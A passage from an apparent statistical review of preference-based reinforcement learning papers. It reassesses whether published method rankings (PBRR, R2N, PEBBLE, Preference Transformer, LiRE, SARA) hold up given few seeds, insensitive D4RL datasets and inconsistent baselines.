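The comparison with static sparse training matters most, because that method leaves out the repeated rewiring that defines R2N. Five runs are not enough to show that rewiring helps on average over the five tasks. R2N was significantly ahead on Humanoid-stand, which accounts for about a third of its average lead. R2N's lead over SET is significant as a single comparison but would not be after correcting for testing four alternatives.

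### PBRR: three runs, then nine

Researchers rarely recheck their own rankings with more runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did so for PBRR, so their paper is the closest in this sample to a direct test of whether a published ranking holds with new seeds.

PBRR starts with a human-written reward function that has a serious flaw. In one of the four environments, the agent controls a group of self-driving cars on a highway and earns reward for a high average speed. It learns to block the on-ramp so that no slower cars can join. The other three involve pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and a small gridworld where an agent waters tomatoes.

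The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Let that policy and a fixed reference policy each produce trajectories, and ask the simulated teacher to compare them in pairs.
3. Fit a correction to the original reward function. The training loss discourages changes where the original function already ranks a pair correctly, and otherwise favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one.
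4. Add the correction to the original function and start again.

The four baselines differ in whether they use the flawed, hand-written reward function. Online-RLHF, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method, learns a reward function from scratch. RRM learns a correction to the hand-written function, as PBRR does, but uses the ordinary preference loss and chooses queries differently. The other two are versions of these methods that keep the policy close to the reference policy. PBRR's lead over Online-RLHF therefore partly reflects the extra information in the hand-written function, and RRM is the fairer comparison.

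Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added six seeds to the original three. Each new seed changed the starting networks, the random events in the environment, the trajectories in the queries and the teacher's answers, so the new runs include all the variation that an online experiment should have. The new runs covered fewer rounds of queries because of limited computing power, except in the gridworld.

With nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than every competitor in at least one round in three environments, but not in the traffic environment. Once the teacher had started answering queries, no competitor was significantly better than PBRR in any environment.

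The criterion for significance is quite strict for any single round, because the two methods' intervals must not overlap. If scores were normal and the summary were the mean, two equally good methods with nine runs each would produce non-overlapping intervals only about 2% of the time. However, PBRR has several chances to pass, because it needs to pass in only one round. Passing against all four competitors by luck would still be unlikely, although the comparisons are not independent because they share PBRR's runs.

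Pooling the old and new runs makes the check less independent. The first three runs led to the claim, so they are more likely than the six new ones to favor PBRR by chance. If PBRR's lead in those three runs were entirely due to chance, about a third of it would remain in the average of all nine. The six new runs alone would have been a cleaner test, though with wider intervals.

PBRR therefore outperforms all four competitors at some point in training in three environments, but whether it does so in the fourth, traffic, is unresolved. The extra runs confirmed most of the original ranking and its main exception. The three-seed results had already shown PBRR and Online-RLHF performing about equally on traffic after two updates. The paper's abstract still says PBRR consistently outperforms the baselines, which is a little too strong for traffic.

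The new seeds cover only this main comparison. Other conclusions, for example that PBRR needs both its special loss and its way of choosing queries, are still based on three runs per method.

### The same baseline in different papers

Nearly every new online method is compared with PEBBLE, so it would be useful to know how much PEBBLE's own score varies between papers. Measuring this requires papers that use the same task, teacher and number of queries, but no two papers in this sample report a PEBBLE score for even the same task and number of queries.

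The existing scores do not isolate the effect of the code. On Cheetah-run, PEBBLE averaged 583 in the SDP paper with 200 queries and 765 in the R2N paper with 1,000 queries and no added noise. Li, Kethireddy and Das reported 635 with 10% of labels wrong. It is not safe to attribute the gap between the first two scores to the extra queries, because in the R2N paper, R2N + PEBBLE with 90% noise scored 499 with 200 queries and only 385 with 1,000.

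The published settings do show that "PEBBLE" refers to different programs:

| Setting | B-Pref | R2N paper |
|---|---|---|
| How PEBBLE chooses pairs of clips | Disagreement between reward models | At random |
| Query sessions on the walking tasks | 10 | 100 |
| Steps between sessions on Walker-walk | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Reward model | 3 layers of 256 units | 4 hidden layers of 128 units |
| Learning rate of the reward model | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
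| Learning rate of the agent on Walker-walk | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

At least one of these differences probably matters. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE did better on Quadruped-walk when it used pairs on which its reward models disagreed than when it used random pairs. The version in the R2N paper uses random pairs, so it may perform worse on that task than PEBBLE could.

Because of this, a PEBBLE score from one paper can't safely be compared with a new method's score from another. The comparison between PEBBLE and R2N + PEBBLE is unaffected, because both use the same settings apart from R2N itself.

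### The verdicts

The table counts the main claims in the four papers, plus the five comparisons between PEBBLE and its successors. For PBRR, each environment counts as one claim.

| Claim | Holds | Unresolved | Reversed | Cannot be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding SDP improves a method | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding R2N improves a method when many inputs are noise | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2N beats another way of limiting connections | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
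| PBRR beats all four competitors at some point in training | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SURF, RUNE or MRN beats PEBBLE | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| PEBBLE beats PrefPPO in most environments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Ten of the 13 claims that hold come from the SDP and R2N papers, which share two authors, and several of those ten rely on the same runs, so the 13 claims are not independent. In all 13, the researchers compared their own method with competing methods they had set up themselves, so adding runs would not remove any advantage from better tuning.

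The researchers who ran the five comparisons between PEBBLE and its successors had no stake in which of these older methods won, and none of the comparisons produced a clear winner. This doesn't contradict the original papers, which may have used tasks or query budgets that suit the successors better. But it does mean that a new method's lead over a successor such as SURF or MRN is not automatically more impressive than a lead over PEBBLE.

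Settling the order of these methods would take a lot of computing time. If MRN's true lead over PEBBLE is the observed 5.8 points, an experiment on the same nine tasks would need about 43 runs per method on each task to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Muslimani and colleagues report that one run of R2N takes 20 to 24 hours on a single graphics processor. At that speed, the 774 runs needed for this one comparison would take one processor about two years.

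## Which rankings of offline methods hold up

Offline agents learn from stored trajectories, and an agent that copies good trajectories can do well whatever reward it receives. Scores on an offline task are therefore informative about reward learning only if a better reward leads to a better policy, and on many popular datasets a better reward barely improves the policy.

### Datasets on which the reward hardly matters

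Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested 17 datasets from D4RL. They replaced every stored reward with zero, or with the average reward of the dataset, and trained policies with an offline algorithm called advantage-weighted regression (AWR). They then compared the true reward with three uninformative alternatives: the zero reward, the constant reward, and a policy that acts at random. With $x_{\text{best}}$ and $x_{\text{worst}}$ as the highest and lowest scores among the three, they define

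$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(x_{\text{true}} - x_{\text{best}},\, 0)}{x_{\text{true}} - x_{\text{worst}}}$$

Degradation near zero means that the true reward adds almost nothing. The table shows five of the 17 datasets.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 86.3% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | 20.0% |
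| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 4138.2 | 3934.7 | 3830.2 | 4.6% |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 623.0 | 615.8 | 587.3 | 1.2% |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 1045.6 | 1127.4 | 954.6 | 0.0% |

Only five datasets reached the 20% that Shin and colleagues required for their own experiments. On six, the constant reward scored higher than the true one. (One of the six, Kitchen-mixed, has inconsistent figures: its printed scores imply a degradation of 0%, but the paper gives 16.7%.)

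AWR shows how this can happen. It trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

over the stored states and actions, where the advantage $A$ measures how much better an action is than the usual one in that state, and $\beta$ is a constant. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and every action gets the same weight. The policy then simply imitates the data, which is enough if the data come from an expert. Random or multi-task data contain many actions that are bad for the task at hand, so the agent needs a reward to tell them apart.

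*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) cites a related finding by Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), who got good policies on D4RL even when the rewards were random or had their sign flipped. Li and colleagues attributed this to a "survival instinct". Offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions that are missing from the data, because they cannot try them out. A pessimistic agent therefore stays close to the stored behaviour, and its policy keeps a robot upright if that behaviour does.

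Shin and colleagues used only three runs per dataset and reported no error bars. AWR also learned poorly on some datasets. On HalfCheetah, it earned 4,096 from mediocre data but only 670 when half of the data came from an expert. A stronger algorithm might make better use of the reward.

Results from a stronger algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), support the same conclusion on at least one dataset. Rajaram and colleagues measured how well learned rewards correlate with the built-in reward, and how well the resulting policies perform. The table shows their results for Preference Transformer, a reward model, on Walker2d-medium-expert, where a two-legged robot must walk.

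| Share of labels flipped | Correlation with built-in reward | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 109.7 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 109.9 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 109.4 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 93.7 |

The correlation with the true reward fell from 0.50 to 0.11 without a visible effect on the score, and a reward with a slightly negative correlation still produced a policy that scored close to the expert's 100. Correlation is an imperfect measure, since a reward can be wrong about individual steps and still guide the agent well. Even so, researchers can't use a dataset with this pattern to distinguish a good reward model from a mediocre one.

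### What insensitive datasets do to an average

Shin and colleagues also compared five ways of choosing which pairs to label, on a scale where the true reward scores 100. The five strategies differed much less on Hopper-medium-replay, where scores ranged from 95 to 104, than on Maze2D-medium, where they ranged from 44 to 86.

If only two of eight datasets respond to the reward, a 20-point lead on those two becomes a 5-point lead in the average over all eight. If all eight are equally noisy, detecting the lead in the overall average takes four times as many runs per dataset as detecting it in the average of those two, and sixteen times as many runs in total.

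Extra runs narrow the interval around a difference, but the estimated difference may also shrink, for example from 20 points to 5. Extra runs can also make an irrelevant difference look certain. On Walker2d-medium-expert, *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports scores of 110.13 ± 0.21 with its learned reward and 107.75 ± 2.02 with the true one, using eight runs each. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.7 to 4.1, so training on the learned reward reliably scores higher than training on the true reward it is supposed to recover. A higher score on this dataset therefore doesn't show that a learned reward is more accurate.

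Choi and colleagues responded by building new datasets from Meta-world robot-arm tasks. They recorded an agent's experience as it learned each task, stopping once it succeeded about half the time. They then trained IQL on the true reward and on three wrong ones. IQL needed the true reward to do well on these tasks. Its success rate, averaged over eight tasks, was 86% with the true reward, 10% with zero reward, 9% with random rewards and 0.3% with the true reward's sign flipped.

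The check also gives each task a baseline for interpreting the other scores. With zero reward, the policy succeeded 24.7% of the time on Sweep Into but less than 1% of the time on Sweep. The standard reward model, trained on 500 labels, reached 24.8% on Sweep Into and did worse than zero reward on two button-pressing tasks. The labels therefore produced no visible improvement on three of the eight tasks.

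### Preference Transformer with human and scripted labels

In the standard preference model, each step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and every step of a clip counts equally. Kim and colleagues relax both assumptions. Their model predicts

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^0_t\, \hat r^0_t + \exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}$$

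where $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ on the whole clip. A single fall can therefore count for more than many ordinary steps.

They compared this model with the standard Markovian model and an LSTM model, whose recurrent network also uses earlier steps but weights all steps equally. All three supplied rewards to IQL on twelve datasets: four in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze (AntMaze), four walking or hopping datasets, and four in which a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can (Robosuite). They ran each method eight times per dataset. Some of the researchers labelled the pairs themselves, and a program labelled them again from the built-in reward.

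Kim and colleagues conclude that their transformer beats both other models on almost all tasks. With human labels, it has the higher mean in 19 of 24 comparisons. They report standard deviations but no confidence intervals. Welch intervals for the difference in means, calculated from their figures, lie entirely above zero in 11 of the 24 comparisons and entirely below zero in none. Eight of those 11 are on AntMaze datasets. On one of these, medium-play, the transformer scored 70.13 ± 3.76 and the LSTM 62.88 ± 5.99, a difference of 7.25 with an interval from 1.8 to 12.7.

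Averages over each group of datasets are more precise. The differences and intervals in the table are also calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Datasets | Labels | Transformer minus Markovian | Transformer minus LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 29.2 (24.2 to 34.2) | 25.1 (21.0 to 29.2) |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 24.0 (19.8 to 28.3) | 11.5 (8.3 to 14.7) |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 21.3 (11.6 to 31.0) | 12.8 (0.9 to 24.6) |
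| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 0.5 (−8.3 to 9.3) | −5.5 (−14.9 to 3.9) |
| Robosuite | Human | 1.9 (−1.2 to 4.9) | 6.0 (2.4 to 9.6) |
| Robosuite | Scripted | 0.3 (−3.0 to 3.6) | 4.3 (−0.4 to 8.9) |
| All twelve | Human | 17.5 (13.8 to 21.1) | 14.6 (10.3 to 18.9) |
| All twelve | Scripted | 8.3 (4.9 to 11.6) | 3.4 (−0.1 to 7.0) |

With human labels, the transformer's overall lead over both the Markovian model and the LSTM holds. With scripted labels, its lead over the Markovian model holds but comes almost entirely from AntMaze, and its lead over the LSTM is unresolved. Even within AntMaze, the scripted comparison with the Markovian model on large-play is inconclusive. The transformer scored 23.13 ± 13.10 and the Markovian model 21.00 ± 14.23, so the interval for the difference runs from about −13 to 17.

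On the walking and hopping datasets, the transformer leads the LSTM by 83.7 to 71.0 with human labels but trails it by 80.1 to 85.6 with scripted ones. Kim and colleagues found that human and scripted labels often disagreed, partly because the built-in reward doesn't account for events such as a robot flipping over, so the source of the labels plausibly has a real effect on the ranking.

But the reversal comes entirely from Hopper-medium-expert, where the transformer leads the LSTM by 30 with human labels and trails it by 47 with scripted ones. The other three datasets together shift slightly the other way. Hopper-medium-expert is also very noisy, with a standard deviation of 41 across runs even with the true reward. Each teacher provided only one set of labels, so the intervals don't include the variation that new labels would bring.

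Rajaram and colleagues left AntMaze out of their experiments because of what they call a critical bug, which the developers of a method called DPPO had reported. If the bug affects these scores, the strongest part of the transformer's lead is in doubt. The overall claims for human labels still hold without AntMaze. Over the other eight datasets, the transformer leads the Markovian model by 11.6 points (6.6 to 16.6) and the LSTM by 9.4 (3.2 to 15.5).

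Some of the scripted results also look like printing errors. The LSTM and the transformer have exactly the same mean and standard deviation on AntMaze medium-play. The LSTM's eight runs on Hopper-medium-replay have a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 6 and 9 for the other two models.

The published figures aren't enough to calculate the interquartile means. For example, the LSTM's result of 57.9 ± 40.6 with human labels on Hopper-medium-replay is consistent with an interquartile mean of 58, but also with one of 68.

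Occasionally, though, a mean and standard deviation nearly determine the individual scores. The Markovian model scored 11.6 ± 30.3 on the same dataset. Scores there can hardly fall below zero, so one run must have reached about 86 while the other seven stayed near 1, and none was close to the mean.

### LiRE on tasks that need a reward

Choi and colleagues used their new datasets to test LiRE, a method that arranges clips in ranked lists. To place a new clip, the teacher compares it with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. The reward model then trains on every pair in the list. A hundred comparisons rank about 47 clips and yield over 1,100 pairs, compared with a hundred pairs when each comparison uses a separate pair.

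LiRE also changes the preference formula. It drops the exponential and keeps rewards positive, so that with $R^0$ and $R^1$ as the total predicted rewards of the two clips,

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{R^1}{R^0 + R^1}$$

The paper reports six seeds per task and averages the last five policies of each run, which gives 30 evaluations per task. It doesn't define the "±", but the smallest scores show that it is the standard deviation over all 30 evaluations. On one button task, the Markovian model scored 0.13 ± 0.50. Two evaluations with a 2% success rate and 28 with zero produce exactly those figures, whereas six run averages with the same mean could not vary so much. The standard deviation between runs can be at most about as large as the reported one, so intervals based on the reported figure are more likely too wide than too narrow.

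The table shows each method's lead over the Markovian model, averaged over the eight tasks with 500 scripted labels. OPRL, by Shin and colleagues, collects labels for pairs on which several reward models disagree. SeqRank builds shorter ranked lists, and IPL and DPPO learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

| Method | Average success rate | Lead over the Markovian model (40.4%) | 95% interval |
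|---|---|---|---|
| LiRE | 74.8% | 34.4 | 29.5 to 39.3 |
| SeqRank | 50.3% | 9.9 | 6.0 to 13.7 |
| OPRL | 42.5% | 2.1 | −1.4 to 5.6 |
| Preference Transformer | 40.9% | 0.5 | −4.7 to 5.7 |
| IPL | 23.8% | −16.6 | −21.7 to −11.5 |
| DPPO | 15.2% | −25.3 | −29.9 to −20.6 |

LiRE's lead over every competitor holds up. Among the older methods, Preference Transformer has no detectable advantage over the standard approach here, which agrees with its results on Robosuite with scripted labels. IPL and DPPO do clearly worse than the standard approach, although they may need different settings on these tasks.

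OPRL's average is uncertain because the main table gives its success rate on Lever Pull as 54.7%, while an appendix table gives 96.0% for what appears to be the same experiment. Using the higher value would raise the average by about five points.

Choi and colleagues ran enough variants to show where LiRE's advantage comes from. The table gives average success rates over the same eight tasks. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

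| Formula | Epochs of reward training | Separate pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 300 | 40.4% | 45.9% |
| Linear | 300 | 53.7% | 74.8% |
| Exponential | 5,000 | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Linear | 5,000 | Not reported | 81.0% |

In the main experiment, which used 300 epochs, replacing the exponential formula with the new one improved a method with ranked lists by 29 points. After 5,000 epochs the improvement was only about six points, so the exponential formula had mostly needed longer training. The Markovian baseline was undertrained too. The extra epochs improved it by 16 points, which is more than SeqRank, OPRL or Preference Transformer gained over it.

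LiRE still leads the better-trained baseline by 24 points, with an interval from about 20 to 29, so the claim holds. Two of LiRE's eight entries at 5,000 epochs are identical, which suggests a copying error, but correcting one could hardly remove a lead this large. LiRE's lead over SeqRank also shrinks from 24.5 points to 13, with an interval from 5.6 to 20.4, when both methods use the linear formula.

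A small experiment with human labels is much less conclusive than it looks. One of the researchers gave 200 judgments for each of three methods on a single button task. With the linear formula, LiRE succeeded 91% of the time and the Markovian model 43%. Each method needs its own comparisons, so each had just one label set, different from the others. Part of the difference could come from which clips came up or how carefully the researcher judged them that day.

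### SARA and the 24 cells

SARA, the method of Rajaram and colleagues, learns a single numerical summary of all the preferred clips instead of using the pairwise formula. It then rewards the agent for behaviour that resembles the summary. Using the whole set is intended to limit the effect of a few wrongly labelled clips.

Rajaram and colleagues flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the human labels for six D4RL datasets. They compared SARA with DPPO, Preference Transformer, and a version of Preference Transformer that ignores the labels it fits worst (PT+ADT). A signed-rank test over the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate gave p-values below 0.01 against all three.

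The 24 combinations are only six datasets repeated at four error rates, so they are not independent. Averaging over the error rates first gives one difference per dataset:

| Dataset | SARA minus Preference Transformer | SARA minus PT+ADT | SARA minus DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-replay | 12.0 | 10.7 | 19.0 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 11.1 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 4.7 | 4.7 | 34.4 |
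| Walker2d-medium-expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| Kitchen-partial | 4.5 | 1.3 | 23.3 |
| Kitchen-mixed | −2.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| **p-value, 24 combinations** | 0.0065 | 0.0016 | 0.0011 |
| **p-value, six datasets** | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.063 |

With six datasets, only the comparison with PT+ADT still has a p-value below 0.05, and correcting for the three comparisons would raise it above that threshold. The evidence that SARA would also win on other datasets is therefore suggestive at best.

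Rajaram and colleagues also tested the methods on two datasets in which a simulated hand turns a pen, but moved the results to the supplement because the scores were noisy and similar across methods. Leaving datasets on which the methods tie out of the main comparison makes a consistent advantage look more general than it is.

The case for SARA is stronger when considering only new runs on the same six datasets, where its lead over each of the three other methods holds. On average, it leads Preference Transformer by 5.5 points (1.8 to 9.2), PT+ADT by 4.9 (1.1 to 8.7) and DPPO by 14.9 (11.1 to 18.6). The published "±" includes variation between test episodes, so the true intervals are probably narrower.

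An average over error rates hides the most interesting part of the result, which is when SARA helps:

| Share of labels flipped | SARA minus Preference Transformer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | −7.0 to 9.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | −5.4 to 7.5 |
| 20% | 10.6 | 3.4 to 17.9 |
| 40% | 9.4 | 1.0 to 17.9 |

This is the pattern one would expect from a method designed to tolerate wrong labels. With few or no flipped labels, the results don't show which of the two methods is better. Rajaram and colleagues similarly say that SARA is not meant to replace the standard model if the labels are good.

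Their most striking figure is less reliable. They write that competing methods can lose up to 73% of their score as the share of wrong labels increases from 0% to 20%. The 73% comes from DPPO on Hopper-medium-expert, where its score fell from 108 to 29. With 40% of labels wrong, DPPO scored 55, and the additional errors are unlikely to have caused that improvement. Similarly, Preference Transformer scored higher on Hopper-medium-replay with 10% of labels wrong than with none.

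SARA's results also depend on datasets that may be poor tests of reward learning. Shin and colleagues examined four of the six datasets, and none reached their 20% threshold. On Kitchen-partial, agents trained on the true reward averaged 45, while Preference Transformer averaged 51 even with 40% of labels flipped. It isn't clear that a method with a higher score on such a dataset has learned the reward more accurately.

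### The same method in two papers

The Markovian model with IQL is a natural baseline for comparing papers, but Kim and colleagues and Choi and colleagues tested different implementations of it on different tasks. Kim and colleagues trained one network with unbounded output, while Choi and colleagues averaged three networks with bounded outputs. Longer training helped this baseline a lot, so smaller differences in setup could matter too.

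Preference Transformer's scores can be compared directly across two studies. Kim and colleagues published the original scores, and Rajaram and colleagues reran the method on four of the same datasets, with the same human labels and the same number of seeds (eight).

| Dataset | Original | Repeated | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-replay | 84.5 ± 4.1 | 74.5 ± 21.3 | 84.7 ± 3.1 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 69.0 ± 33.9 | 89.6 ± 28.3 | 80.5 ± 48.1 |
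| Walker2d-medium-replay | 71.3 ± 10.3 | 74.4 ± 8.0 | 78.2 ± 5.8 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 110.1 ± 0.2 | 109.7 ± 1.1 | 108.4 ± 5.4 |
| Average | 83.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 |

The two averages differ by 3.3 points, with an interval from −6.0 to 12.7, so the replication is compatible with the original. This is reassuring, even though the two groups used different IQL code and Rajaram and colleagues report the highest point of a smoothed curve.

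Scores on single datasets are much less stable, enough to reverse a comparison. On Hopper-medium-expert, SARA scores 11 points above the original result for Preference Transformer but 9 points below the repeated one, so a paper that copied the older score instead of rerunning the method would have reported a win for SARA. On Hopper-medium-replay, copying the older score would have turned a ten-point lead into a tie.

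### Reporting and verdicts

The four papers differ most in what their error bars measure and in whether they check that the reward matters.

| Work | Datasets in the main comparison | Runs per dataset | What "±" shows | Tests wrong rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | 5 selected from 17 | 3 | No error bars | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | 12 | 8 | Standard deviation | No |
| Choi and colleagues | 8 | 6 | Standard deviation over 30 evaluations | Yes |
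| Rajaram and colleagues | 6 | 8 | Standard deviation, including variation between episodes | No |

Shin and colleagues claim that asking about pairs on which reward models disagree is the best strategy, which readers can't check without error bars. They also write that this strategy beat random queries on all five selected datasets, but in their table it did so on only four. On the fifth, the traffic task Flow Merge, random queries scored 110 and the disagreement strategy scored 89.

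| Claim | Holds | Unresolved | Reversed | Cannot be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer beats the Markovian and LSTM models, human labels | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, scripted labels | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LiRE beats each of six competitors | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SARA beats each of three competitors, averaged over error rates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An older method beats the Markovian model on the tasks of Choi and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
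| Disagreement queries beat random ones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Every verdict applies to new training runs on the same datasets and labels. Twelve of the 13 claims that hold are about a method the researchers developed themselves. When Choi and colleagues compared five older methods with the Markovian model, only SeqRank was clearly better. The two reversals, for IPL and DPPO, apply to these implementations on these tasks and don't disprove results that the methods' developers obtained elsewhere.

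Neither Kim and colleagues nor Rajaram and colleagues report how IQL scores with zero reward on their datasets, so readers can't tell how much of each score came from the learned reward. Adding this baseline would take one more set of policy runs per dataset, with no labels or reward model.
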